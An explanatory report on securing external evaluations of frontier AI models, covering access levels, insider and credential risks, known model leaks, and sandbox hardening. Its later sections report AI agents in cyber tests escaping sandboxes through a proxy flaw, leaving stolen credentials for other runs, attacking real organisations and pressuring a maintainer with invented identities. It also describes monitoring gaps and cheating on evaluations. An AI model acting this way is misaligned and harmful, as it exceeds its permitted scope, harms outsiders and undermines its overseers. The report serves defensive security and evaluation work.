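# Trusted evaluation environments and access security for external evaluators of frontier AI models

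## What is an evaluation environment, and who has to trust whom?

An evaluation environment is all the hardware, software, accounts and network connections that someone uses to test an AI model and record the results. In an external evaluation, the tester belongs to a different organisation from the company that built the model, known as the developer. Each organisation holds part of the environment and can lose something through the part the other holds.

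External evaluators work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers usually keep these models closed, which means outsiders can send requests to a model but cannot download its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Developers withhold the weights because anyone who copies them can run the model.

### Who tests, and what they test for

Some evaluators are government bodies. Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and within about two years the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in cyber security, chemistry, biology and other fields, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has tested models before release and has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

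Others are private organisations. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, names several. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. AVERI works on safety and security audits, and Irregular works on cyber security. METR measures, among other things, how much general-purpose work a model can do by itself, and has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

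Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a recent example. The evaluators gave OpenAI's model real, current software and hardware to attack, with no planted flaws, and it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used products, so the records of the test were themselves dangerous. Hurel and colleagues also list propensity tests, which check whether the model deceives or sabotages its task; safeguard tests, which check whether the protections hold when someone attacks them; and uplift studies, which examine how far a malicious person gets with the model's help.

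### The parts of the environment

To run an evaluation, a researcher logs in to an account from a workstation and starts the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools and records what it does. The harness sends a request across the network to an API, the interface through which outsiders reach a model on the developer's servers. The machines behind the API hold the weights and compute the answer. If the task requires action, such as running a program the model has just written, the harness carries out the model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should confine their effects. The evaluator's systems log transcripts and logins, and the developer's systems log every request they receive.

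METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the evaluator's side of security in unusual detail. Staff log in only with FIDO2, a phishing-resistant standard, and can reach most services only from preapproved devices, which run only allowlisted applications. Researchers reach models through a virtual private network and then an internal proxy that checks an authorisation token on every request. The evaluation platform shows each researcher only the transcripts of models they have clearance for. When a developer shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and makes a secret copy of its own agent and analysis code for the people on that evaluation.

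These measures protect only the evaluator's side. The API and the servers belong to the developer, and METR cannot secure them with anything it installs on its own laptops.

### How deep the access goes

Black-box access lets the evaluator query the model and read its outputs. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see or adjust some of the model's internals, and white-box access gives full access to the weights and internal computations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which also cover how much the developer discloses about the model and how much time the evaluator gets.

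AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It can still include a "helpful-only" variant, a version of the model not trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator can ask both models the same biology questions to learn whether the ordinary model is refusing to answer or is unable to.

At AL2 the evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data) and read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. If a model gets a multiple-choice question right 70% of the time, an evaluator using ten black-box samples can estimate that rate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14). The log-probability of the correct letter gives the rate directly in one query, at least when the model answers without reasoning first.

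AL3 gives evaluators access to the model's activations, the values inside the network as it processes a text. An evaluator can train a small classifier on them, called a probe, to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Researchers have done this on models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

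Papers disagree about what each access level includes. Charnock and colleagues place the raw chain of thought (the model's written reasoning before its answer) and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) at AL1, while Hurel and colleagues adopt the same scale but move both to AL2. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models with raw chains of thought, which is AL1 access under Charnock and colleagues' version and partly AL2 under Hurel and colleagues'. A contract that promises "AL1 access" should therefore list what that access includes.

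Time is often the tighter limit. Charnock and colleagues set at least 20 business days even for AL1, the same minimum as in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with so little time will not spend days of it checking the developer's servers.

### The trusted computing base, with a small example

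In computer security, the parts of a system on which a guarantee rests are called the trusted computing base (TCB). NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry defines it as all of a system's protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) draws the boundary in a way that is easier to apply. Security depends on what is inside the TCB, and anything outside it can misbehave without harming security. A trusted component is critical to security but may still be insecure, as TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry notes.

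Suppose an evaluator sends 500 questions through a developer's API, gets 350 correct answers and reports a score of 70%. AISI describes such tests, with hundreds of questions and automatic scoring, as a common way to assess capabilities quickly. Chance alone gives the score a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, but several components of the setup could shift it much more.

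| Component | Who controls it | How it could falsify the score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answer key | Evaluator | The key contains errors |
| Harness and grader | Evaluator, or another company if its model does the grading | The software misreads answers or accepts wrong ones |
| Workstation and results file | Evaluator | Malware or a careless edit changes the record |
| Account and API key | Developer issues them, evaluator holds them | The account identifies the tester, whose requests can then get special treatment |
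| Network | Internet carriers | Lost requests, if the harness counts them as wrong answers |
| API gateway and safety filters | Developer | Requests go to another model version, or a filter blocks correct answers |
| Machines running the model | Developer or its cloud provider | Altered settings, a hidden prompt or a compressed copy of the model |
| Weights | Developer | Training included the test questions, or the model underperforms when it detects a test |
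| Published report | Evaluator | The evaluator picks the most convenient of several runs |

None of this requires bad faith. If a filter blocks 50 answers that the model would have got right, the score drops to 60%, and the evaluator may never learn why. A larger test doesn't help, because running 5,000 questions through the same filter only estimates the wrong score more precisely.

The network is the only component that the evaluator can largely remove from the trusted computing base (TCB). With sound encryption, a carrier can delay or drop a message but cannot alter it unnoticed, and a well-designed harness logs a dropped message as an error and resends the question. The evaluator can inspect its own components or ask someone else to, but it must rely on what the developer tells it about the gateway, the serving machines and the weights.

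*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) draws a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars inferred from steering, speed and air pressure that an official test was under way. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing its system and keeps control of the system throughout.

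When the model being tested is an AI agent, meaning that it acts through tools over many steps, the TCB also includes the sandbox. Such a model can act on the apparatus that measures it. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Insiders on both sides

An account of who has to trust whom must also include people. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the American cyber security agency CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. In evaluations, the risk comes from insiders who misuse that access and from outsiders who steal it.

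By this definition, a METR researcher with a key to an unreleased model is an insider of the developer, even without an employment contract. The researcher remains an insider after the key expires because they still know what they learned. Likewise, a developer's engineer who can read the API logs is an insider of the evaluator, because the logs show the evaluator's questions. METR restricts who may see which transcripts, which limits what any single insider could leak. Hurel and colleagues list insiders, alongside states, criminals and competitors, among the actors behind several of the risks they catalogue.

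### Four guarantees that pull against each other

Whether an evaluation environment is secure depends on which of four guarantees is meant. The developer wants to keep its assets secret, including the weights, the architecture, the training methods, the details of its safeguards, and sometimes the existence of the model. The evaluator wants to keep its tests and notes secret. Both of them, and the public, need integrity of the evidence, meaning that the reported result came from the stated model by the stated procedure. Everyone also needs containment, meaning that the model's actions stay inside the test. Each guarantee has its own trusted computing base (TCB). For instance, the developer's logging system hardly affects the accuracy of the 70% score, but it is central to whether the 500 questions stay secret.

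Evaluators have practical reasons to keep their tests secret. Questions that get into training data no longer measure what a model can work out for itself, and publishing tests on weapons or hacking can be dangerous. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark whose creators tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of problems and kept the fully private set away from OpenAI's API.

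The same paper expresses the conflict between the two kinds of secrecy in set notation. Pₘ is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and Rₑ is the information the evaluator requires from the owner. Pₑ is the information the evaluator wants to keep private, and Rₘ is the information the owner requires from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if either overlap, Pₘ ∩ Rₑ or Pₑ ∩ Rₘ, contains anything, and a mutual privacy problem if both do. Activations fall in the first overlap, since they help the evaluator and could help a thief reconstruct the model. Test questions fall in the second overlap indirectly. The owner has no explicit need to read them, but it wants assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get that is to watch the evaluator's requests, which contain the questions.

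A measure that secures one guarantee can weaken another. Monitoring the evaluator's traffic protects the developer's assets but exposes the tests. Log-probabilities give evaluators better evidence, but outsiders can use them to infer parts of a model's architecture. A sandbox with no internet connection contains an agent better, but the agent may score lower than it would with the tools an attacker could download. The guarantees can also fail separately, as when a test produces an accurate score while the agent does damage elsewhere. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

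Some dispute that evaluators should keep their methods from developers. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors find more had they known the approach in advance. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit from deeper access and fuller information, though they would rediscover some things the developer already knew. That is a fair answer, but it requires the developer to reveal more of its own secrets to the evaluator.

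### Where an evaluation can run

How these conflicts fall out depends largely on where the model runs and who administers the machines.

An evaluation can run on the evaluator's own systems. This is straightforward for models with public weights, and it lets the evaluator keep its tests private and know directly which weights produced the answers. With a closed model, the developer would have to hand over the weights, the asset it guards most closely, and they would be no more secure than the evaluator's systems.

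In the common arrangement, the model stays on the developer's systems and the evaluator reaches it through an API. The evaluator can keep the harness and sandbox on its own systems. A purpose-built API can offer some grey-box and white-box tools without releasing the weights, but the developer can see every question the evaluator sends. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store requests, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that the promise is kept.

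Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises, for which Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing measures from other industries, such as document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening. Evaluators can see far more this way, especially in an embedded evaluation, where they work inside the company with access like an employee's. But if they also use the company's laptops and network, control of the workstation and the results file passes from the evaluator to the developer. The company being evaluated then controls almost every component in the table.

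The remaining option is a protected environment that neither side controls alone. A neutral intermediary could run it, see the whole evaluation, and tell each party only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides running code and data from the machine's owner, could take over part of the intermediary's role. Researchers have demonstrated an evaluation that uses one, but it handled only benchmark tests, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture.

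## What can go wrong when outsiders are given access to a model?

A developer that admits evaluators gives outsiders access to things it has spent heavily to keep secret. In a May 2026 paper for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues tried to identify what might go wrong and match each danger with a remedy. They ran three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted individual experts, hearing from 39 people in all, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier developers. The project was funded by Google, one of the companies that decide how much evaluators may see.

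The paper by Hurel and colleagues covers private evaluators and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government testers such as AISI. They warn that some of the threats are hypothetical, inferred from the design of current models. Developers disclose few incidents, so it was often hard to tell which threats had already occurred.

### Seven kinds of risk

In model theft, an adversary obtains a working copy of the model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means querying the model on a large scale and training another model on its answers. In capability reconstruction, a rival steals enough knowledge of the training methods and data to build a similar model without copying any files.

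Model manipulation changes the model, for instance by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour). The change lasts and affects everyone who later uses the model. In a jailbreak, or safety bypass, the attacker uses carefully written inputs to get around the safeguards without changing the model, and the effect ends with the session.

Accidental exposure can result from a badly configured folder or a careless disclosure, without any adversary. Credential compromise means someone steals an evaluator's password, key or login token. Access persistence means an evaluator's access stays open after the agreed period and someone exploits it. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a result of the other seven problems. They mostly set aside harm that a model causes by itself, such as by breaking out of its test environment.

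They give a real example of each risk, but few of the examples involve evaluators. For credential compromise, they cite a 2025 attack in which hackers stole login tokens from a chatbot made by Salesloft and used them to copy large volumes of Salesforce customers' data. For manipulation, they cite WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned a model that anyone could download. These cases show that the dangers are real in the software industry, but not how often evaluators cause them.

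### The Access–Risk Matrix

The paper's main tool is a grid, the Access–Risk Matrix. Each row is a type of access: querying the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, seeing its configuration, training data or evaluation results, using its connected tools, and reaching the computers it runs on. The columns are the seven risks plus weaponisation. The paper rates a cell "high" if the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps significantly but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly or slightly.

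Suppose an evaluator is first allowed to send questions to a model, and later to fine-tune it to find out how dangerous it becomes once its safety training is removed. The ratings change as follows.

| Risk | Querying the model | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium: mass queries can feed a distilled copy | Medium: a thief could take the weights with the safety training removed |
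| Capability reconstruction | Low: probing shows what the model can do | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High: poisoning, backdoors, removal of safety controls |
| Jailbreak | High: patterns in the refusals show how to get past them | High: fine-tuning can undo safety training |
| Weaponisation | Medium: working jailbreaks can spread | High: an attacker can exploit a planted backdoor |
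| Accidental exposure | Low: a tester reveals a weakness by mistake | Medium: experiments have unforeseen effects |
| Credential compromise | Medium: testers leak or carelessly share logins | Medium: a thief gains wider privileges |
| Access persistence | Medium: long access allows slow extraction | High: an intruder can keep altering the model |

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access, and rate querying the model and seeing evaluation results as among the least risky. They call these ratings indicative.

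The ratings measure how much a type of access helps an attacker, not how likely the attack is or how much it would harm the developer. Querying is rated "high" for jailbreaks because people jailbreak models by sending them inputs, which any paying customer can do. Giving an evaluator access adds to this risk mainly when the model is unreleased or is a version that does not refuse requests. The risk from manipulation, also rated "high", depends on whether anyone else can use the altered model. If the developer confines the evaluator's fine-tuning to a separate copy, as the paper recommends, a backdoor in that copy harms nobody unless someone deploys it.

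### What has leaked so far

In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, was soon on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. According to Hurel and colleagues, Meta had sent it out without restricting access to the underlying software and model. In an Alignment Forum post, Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe a similar leak in January 2024. The French developer Mistral had shared a full model with a few other companies, and an employee of one of them leaked it.

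Both companies lost the actual model weights, and no one can recall weights that strangers have downloaded. But neither leak came from a safety audit, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge. Mistral's partners had the model so that they could develop applications.

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to a limited set of organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the day it was announced. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

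To find the model, the unauthorized users guessed its online address from the naming formats of earlier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They knew those formats from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, which attackers had entered through a compromised open-source tool. Keeping the address secret therefore depended on the security of companies that had no part in testing Mythos.

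The group could use the model, but there is no report that it obtained the weights. It reportedly still had access about two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its story. Bloomberg's source said the group could also access other unreleased Anthropic models.

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, but Anthropic has not confirmed the breach. The company said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had seen no sign that its own systems were affected. If the reports are right, a contractor's login and a correct guess were enough to gain access to the model. A server that checked whether the account had permission to use that model should have refused the request.

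The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, the security executive David Lindner estimates that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and calls a leak nearly inevitable. An evaluation with half a dozen named testers exposes the model to far fewer people.

### The evaluator as an insider

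A valid login gets an evaluator past the defences that keep strangers out, so the developer depends on the evaluator's staff to guard that login carefully. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers often first break into an organisation with stolen credentials, and that leaked keys can stay valid for months.

Excessive permissions make a stolen account more damaging. If an account meant for reading test results also gives access to the machines that run the model, the thief gets both. Hurel and colleagues rate access to those machines as "high" risk for credential compromise and persistence, and consider it the hardest kind of access to detect and revoke.

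An evaluator's account can also stay open after the evaluation ends, when staff move to other work and nobody closes it. The example Hurel and colleagues give is of a different failure, in which an Anthropic contractor left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone. They report no evidence that anyone misused the folder, and they cite no case in which an evaluator's forgotten account led to a breach.

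Evaluators remember what they learned after a company closes their accounts. This includes explicit information, such as a development plan or a description of an internal workflow, and tacit knowledge, such as how a company's engineers approach a security problem or get better performance out of an agent. Charnock and colleagues warned in January 2026 that evaluators who test models for several companies may pass on what they know without meaning to. Evaluators who work inside a company also overhear conversations unrelated to their assignment.

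Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Its sources were people familiar with private negotiations, one of whom said that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

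How much harm that ban would do depends on whether it applies to individuals or whole organisations. If it applies to individuals, an evaluation organisation can send different people to each company. If it applies to organisations, it would prevent a group like METR from comparing several developers' practices from the inside, and few other groups are qualified to replace it.

### Which control meets which risk

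Least privilege means giving each person only the access that the task requires, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen login. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story from October 2026, describes a generous version. Six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The weakness of least privilege is that evaluators cannot know in advance everything they will need. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore want developers to grant further requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to share that reason with the evaluator.

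Short-lived credentials limit the harm from both theft and forgotten accounts. If a key expires every evening, a thief can use it for a day at most, and if an account closes automatically when the contract ends, nobody has to remember to close it. Hurel and colleagues also recommend hardware security keys, physical devices that a thief would need in addition to a stolen password. These measures don't stop evaluators from misusing their own valid logins or lending them to friends.

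Developers need logs of who connected and what they did, which can reveal an evaluator straying outside the agreed scope. They also need a way to revoke access, since cutting it off within minutes can limit the damage. Distillation is harder to detect from logs, because a large evaluation also sends thousands of automated queries. The Mythos group reportedly tried to avoid Anthropic's notice by giving the model only simple tasks, such as creating websites. Detailed logs also expose the evaluator's tests to the developer.

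Vetting people's backgrounds before they get access guards against deliberate spies and thieves. International nuclear inspection goes further by requiring a state's consent to each inspector, partly to protect the state's industrial secrets. An AI developer with the same power could turn away people it finds inconvenient. Anthropic and OpenAI already choose who reviews them, and experts have told Reuters that this puts the evaluators' independence in question. Having someone other than the developer do the vetting would keep the security check without giving the developer a veto.

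Escorts keep visitors out of rooms and systems that aren't part of the review, and they make sense near the machines that hold the weights. They make much less sense in interviews, because an employee is unlikely to describe a safety problem frankly while a colleague listens. METR has proposed that developers allow private conversations with staff. Seating evaluators away from unrelated projects also reduces what they overhear, without interfering with interviews.

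To protect the weights, Volkov and colleagues recommend secure rooms based on the SCIF, a room where governments keep secret intelligence. Auditors hand in their phones and belongings at the door, work with full access inside, and cannot bring in or take out paper or storage devices. A cheaper variant is a locked-down laptop with no USB port or printer connection, which works only as a screen and keyboard for a remote computer.

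Both rely on the model being large. The one that Mistral lost had 70 billion parameters, or about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Someone copying them out by hand at ten bytes a second, a speed few typists reach, would need more than 400 years. But a training trick may fit into one sentence, which an auditor can remember after leaving. Secure rooms also cost money and slow people down, though Volkov and colleagues do not say by how much.

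Screening documents and data before they leave the evaluation environment guards against accidental exposure and deliberate copying. Health researchers already work this way in trusted research environments, where staff check results before release. For AI evaluations, a lawyer could review the evaluators' notes, or a third party could hold them. But if the developer does the screening, it reads the notes before anyone else and can withhold whatever it dislikes.

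Only a contract can restrict how evaluators use what they remember from an engagement. It can include a cooling-off period, which bars them from joining a competitor after the engagement until what they know has lost value. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point to an American rule that stops certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work for a year from institutions they have supervised. But that rule is meant to prevent examiners from going easy on a bank that might hire them, and it does not stop them from joining the bank's rivals. A ban on joining rivals would cover most of the employers who want an evaluator's skills, which would make recruitment harder in a field that is short of people.

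### Does security justify shallow access?

Outsiders who can only send prompts cannot copy the weights directly, plant a backdoor or study the architecture closely. A cautious developer might therefore limit every evaluator to API access on security grounds.

The known leaks don't support that conclusion. Meta's and Mistral's weights leaked because the companies had sent out the files. A purpose-built API can give deeper access without releasing the weights, so those leaks show the risk of sending out weights, not of giving deeper access. The Mythos group is only known to have used the model, so limiting evaluators to prompts would not have stopped it. The matrix likewise rates credential compromise "medium" for both querying a model and changing its internals.

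Shallow access can also hurt safety by leaving flaws undiscovered. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting could make an agent's activity look like another kind of traffic, which the monitors did not cover. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

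Charnock, Williams and colleagues go further and argue that access on the developer's premises can be deeper and safer than remote access. A remote evaluator's credentials pass over the internet and depend on the security of the evaluator's network. On site, the developer can provide managed laptops, locked rooms and escorts, although the laptops may also let it watch the evaluator work. The argument is convincing for protecting weights and login details but weaker for protecting ideas because, as Charnock and colleagues concede, people inside the building come across more sensitive information, some of it by chance.

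The case for embedded assessments also rests mostly on reasoning and on practice in other industries, because very few have taken place. Working on site does not guarantee deep access either. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in July and August 2026, they worked on site for six days but could not query the model involved.

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), but they also questioned whether a developer can enforce its rules on outsiders as it does on employees. Charnock, Williams and colleagues respond that evaluators under strict cooling-off terms might be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to go directly to a competitor.

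That answer works for job changes but not for everyday conduct. A company can dismiss an employee who breaks its security rules and carry on with its work. But if it expels an evaluator, the evaluation may stop, and the public cannot easily tell whether the evaluator broke a rule or found something the company wanted to hide.

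## How should the sandbox and network be set up when the model may break out?

The controls on logins, rooms and notes restrict people, but an AI agent can run programs and open network connections, so the test environment has to restrict the model too. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real organisations during cyber security tests. The models reached the internet in different ways, so no single fix covers every case.

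### The 2026 incidents

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sandbox during ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse to see the models' full ability. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, and the models could install software only through a package proxy, an internal server that fetches software libraries from the internet and keeps copies. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the proxy to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into its production systems to get them.

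OpenAI had counted on the proxy to replace internet access, but the proxy was itself connected to the internet, so an agent that controlled it had internet access too. OpenAI had also meant to isolate each run from the others. But it explains in its later technical report that many runs shared one login to the proxy, and that agents used it to leave notes, including credentials they had found, for agents in other runs to use.

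After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All three involved an environment built by Irregular. Anthropic's prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out.

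In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so that it was available. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic and Irregular had each believed that the network was closed, and neither had tested it well enough to discover that it was not.

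Other Irregular customers had the same problem. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website from an Irregular environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) names Meta as a third affected developer. According to a commentary in SC Media, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular has said that its customers' disclosures all stem from one fault in a single evaluation scenario. But Anthropic says its three incidents used three different fictional scenarios, so the fault was presumably in something the scenarios shared. Using the same evaluator gives developers comparable results, but it also means that one mistake by the evaluator can affect all of them.

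AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The ten runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

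No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had not expected them to use it against people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

Better-behaved models would make all of this less dangerous, but evaluators cannot assume that the next model will behave better, and they often test a model because nobody yet knows how it behaves. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In AISI's simulations, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

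### A hardened configuration, step by step

At the end of August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, set out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic admits there that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The new practices add several more layers, and Anthropic says it also follows them internally.

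**Closing the network.** The evaluator builds a hardened sandbox with no internet access except a connection to the model's API, which is needed because the model runs on the developer's servers. Everything else the agent needs, such as software libraries, hacking tools and manuals, should be in the sandbox before the run starts. This takes more preparation than using a server that fetches packages on request, but OpenAI's models got out through such a server.

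The API connection can also give an agent internet access if the developer's API offers hosted tools, such as web search, and the agent can switch them on. The evaluator can prevent this by routing API traffic through a gateway that forwards only plain requests to the model under test. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance that also recommends a strict list of allowed destinations and a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

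An agent that holds an API key could use it to run unmonitored copies of the model. Anthropic therefore wants keys kept out of the sandbox. The gateway can add the key to each request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent never sees the key.

Anthropic's list still relies heavily on a single barrier. OpenAI is building two layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one around the whole computing cluster, so that an agent that defeats the first still faces the second. It is also adding controls that prevent a compromised service from changing its own network rules. The American guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that are discarded after one run. Single-use machines and separate credentials for each run would have given agents far fewer places to leave notes for one another.

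Someone must confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, since a later change can reopen it. The tester should start the sandbox exactly as the evaluation will, try to reach the API and several outside addresses from inside it, and confirm that only the connection to the API succeeds. This is a better check than reading the configuration file, which only records what an engineer intended. The test takes minutes and would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environment.

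Anthropic also asks evaluators to have the model test its own sandbox. The model first analyses the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, the model has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.

The trial needs many runs because evaluations involve many. If the model escapes in one run in 1,000, a trial of 20 runs would have a 98% chance of no escapes, while an evaluation of 3,000 runs would have a 95% chance of at least one.

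An agent can also learn sensitive information without escaping the sandbox. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform had worked out the institute's name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite some countermeasures already in place. For an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets, traces of other work inside the sandbox are themselves a leak.

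**Making sure the task can be solved.** When a target is offline or a puzzle has no answer, agents look for other routes. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to one another. An unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may only be very hard, and agents given longer to work were also more likely to join in, so impossible tasks are probably not the only cause. At AISI, some agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

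The simplest way to check that a challenge is solvable is to replay a known solution in the finished environment, which also shows that the target is running. But some of the most informative tests have no known solution. When Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra real software with no planted flaws, nobody could have known beforehand which challenges were solvable. In such tests, the agent needs an accepted way to give up. In the January incident that Anthropic found late, a version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

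**Writing boundaries as instructions.** Every prompt should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Anthropic wants evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second sentence is false, it gives the model a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the exercise. That happened in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and none of those prompts specified which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 took the date on the machines, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. Evaluators should also check that no fictional target shares its name with a real website, or use the domain names reserved for testing, which nobody can register.

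Evaluators should always give the model clear instructions, which take little effort, but instructions cannot replace a closed network. After its incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and standing instructions of its public products. Anthropic's experiments were less encouraging. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, but Mythos 5 carried on even after they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

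A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live throughout the run and compare them with the stated scope. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic's internal monitor blocks a suspicious action before the computer carries it out.

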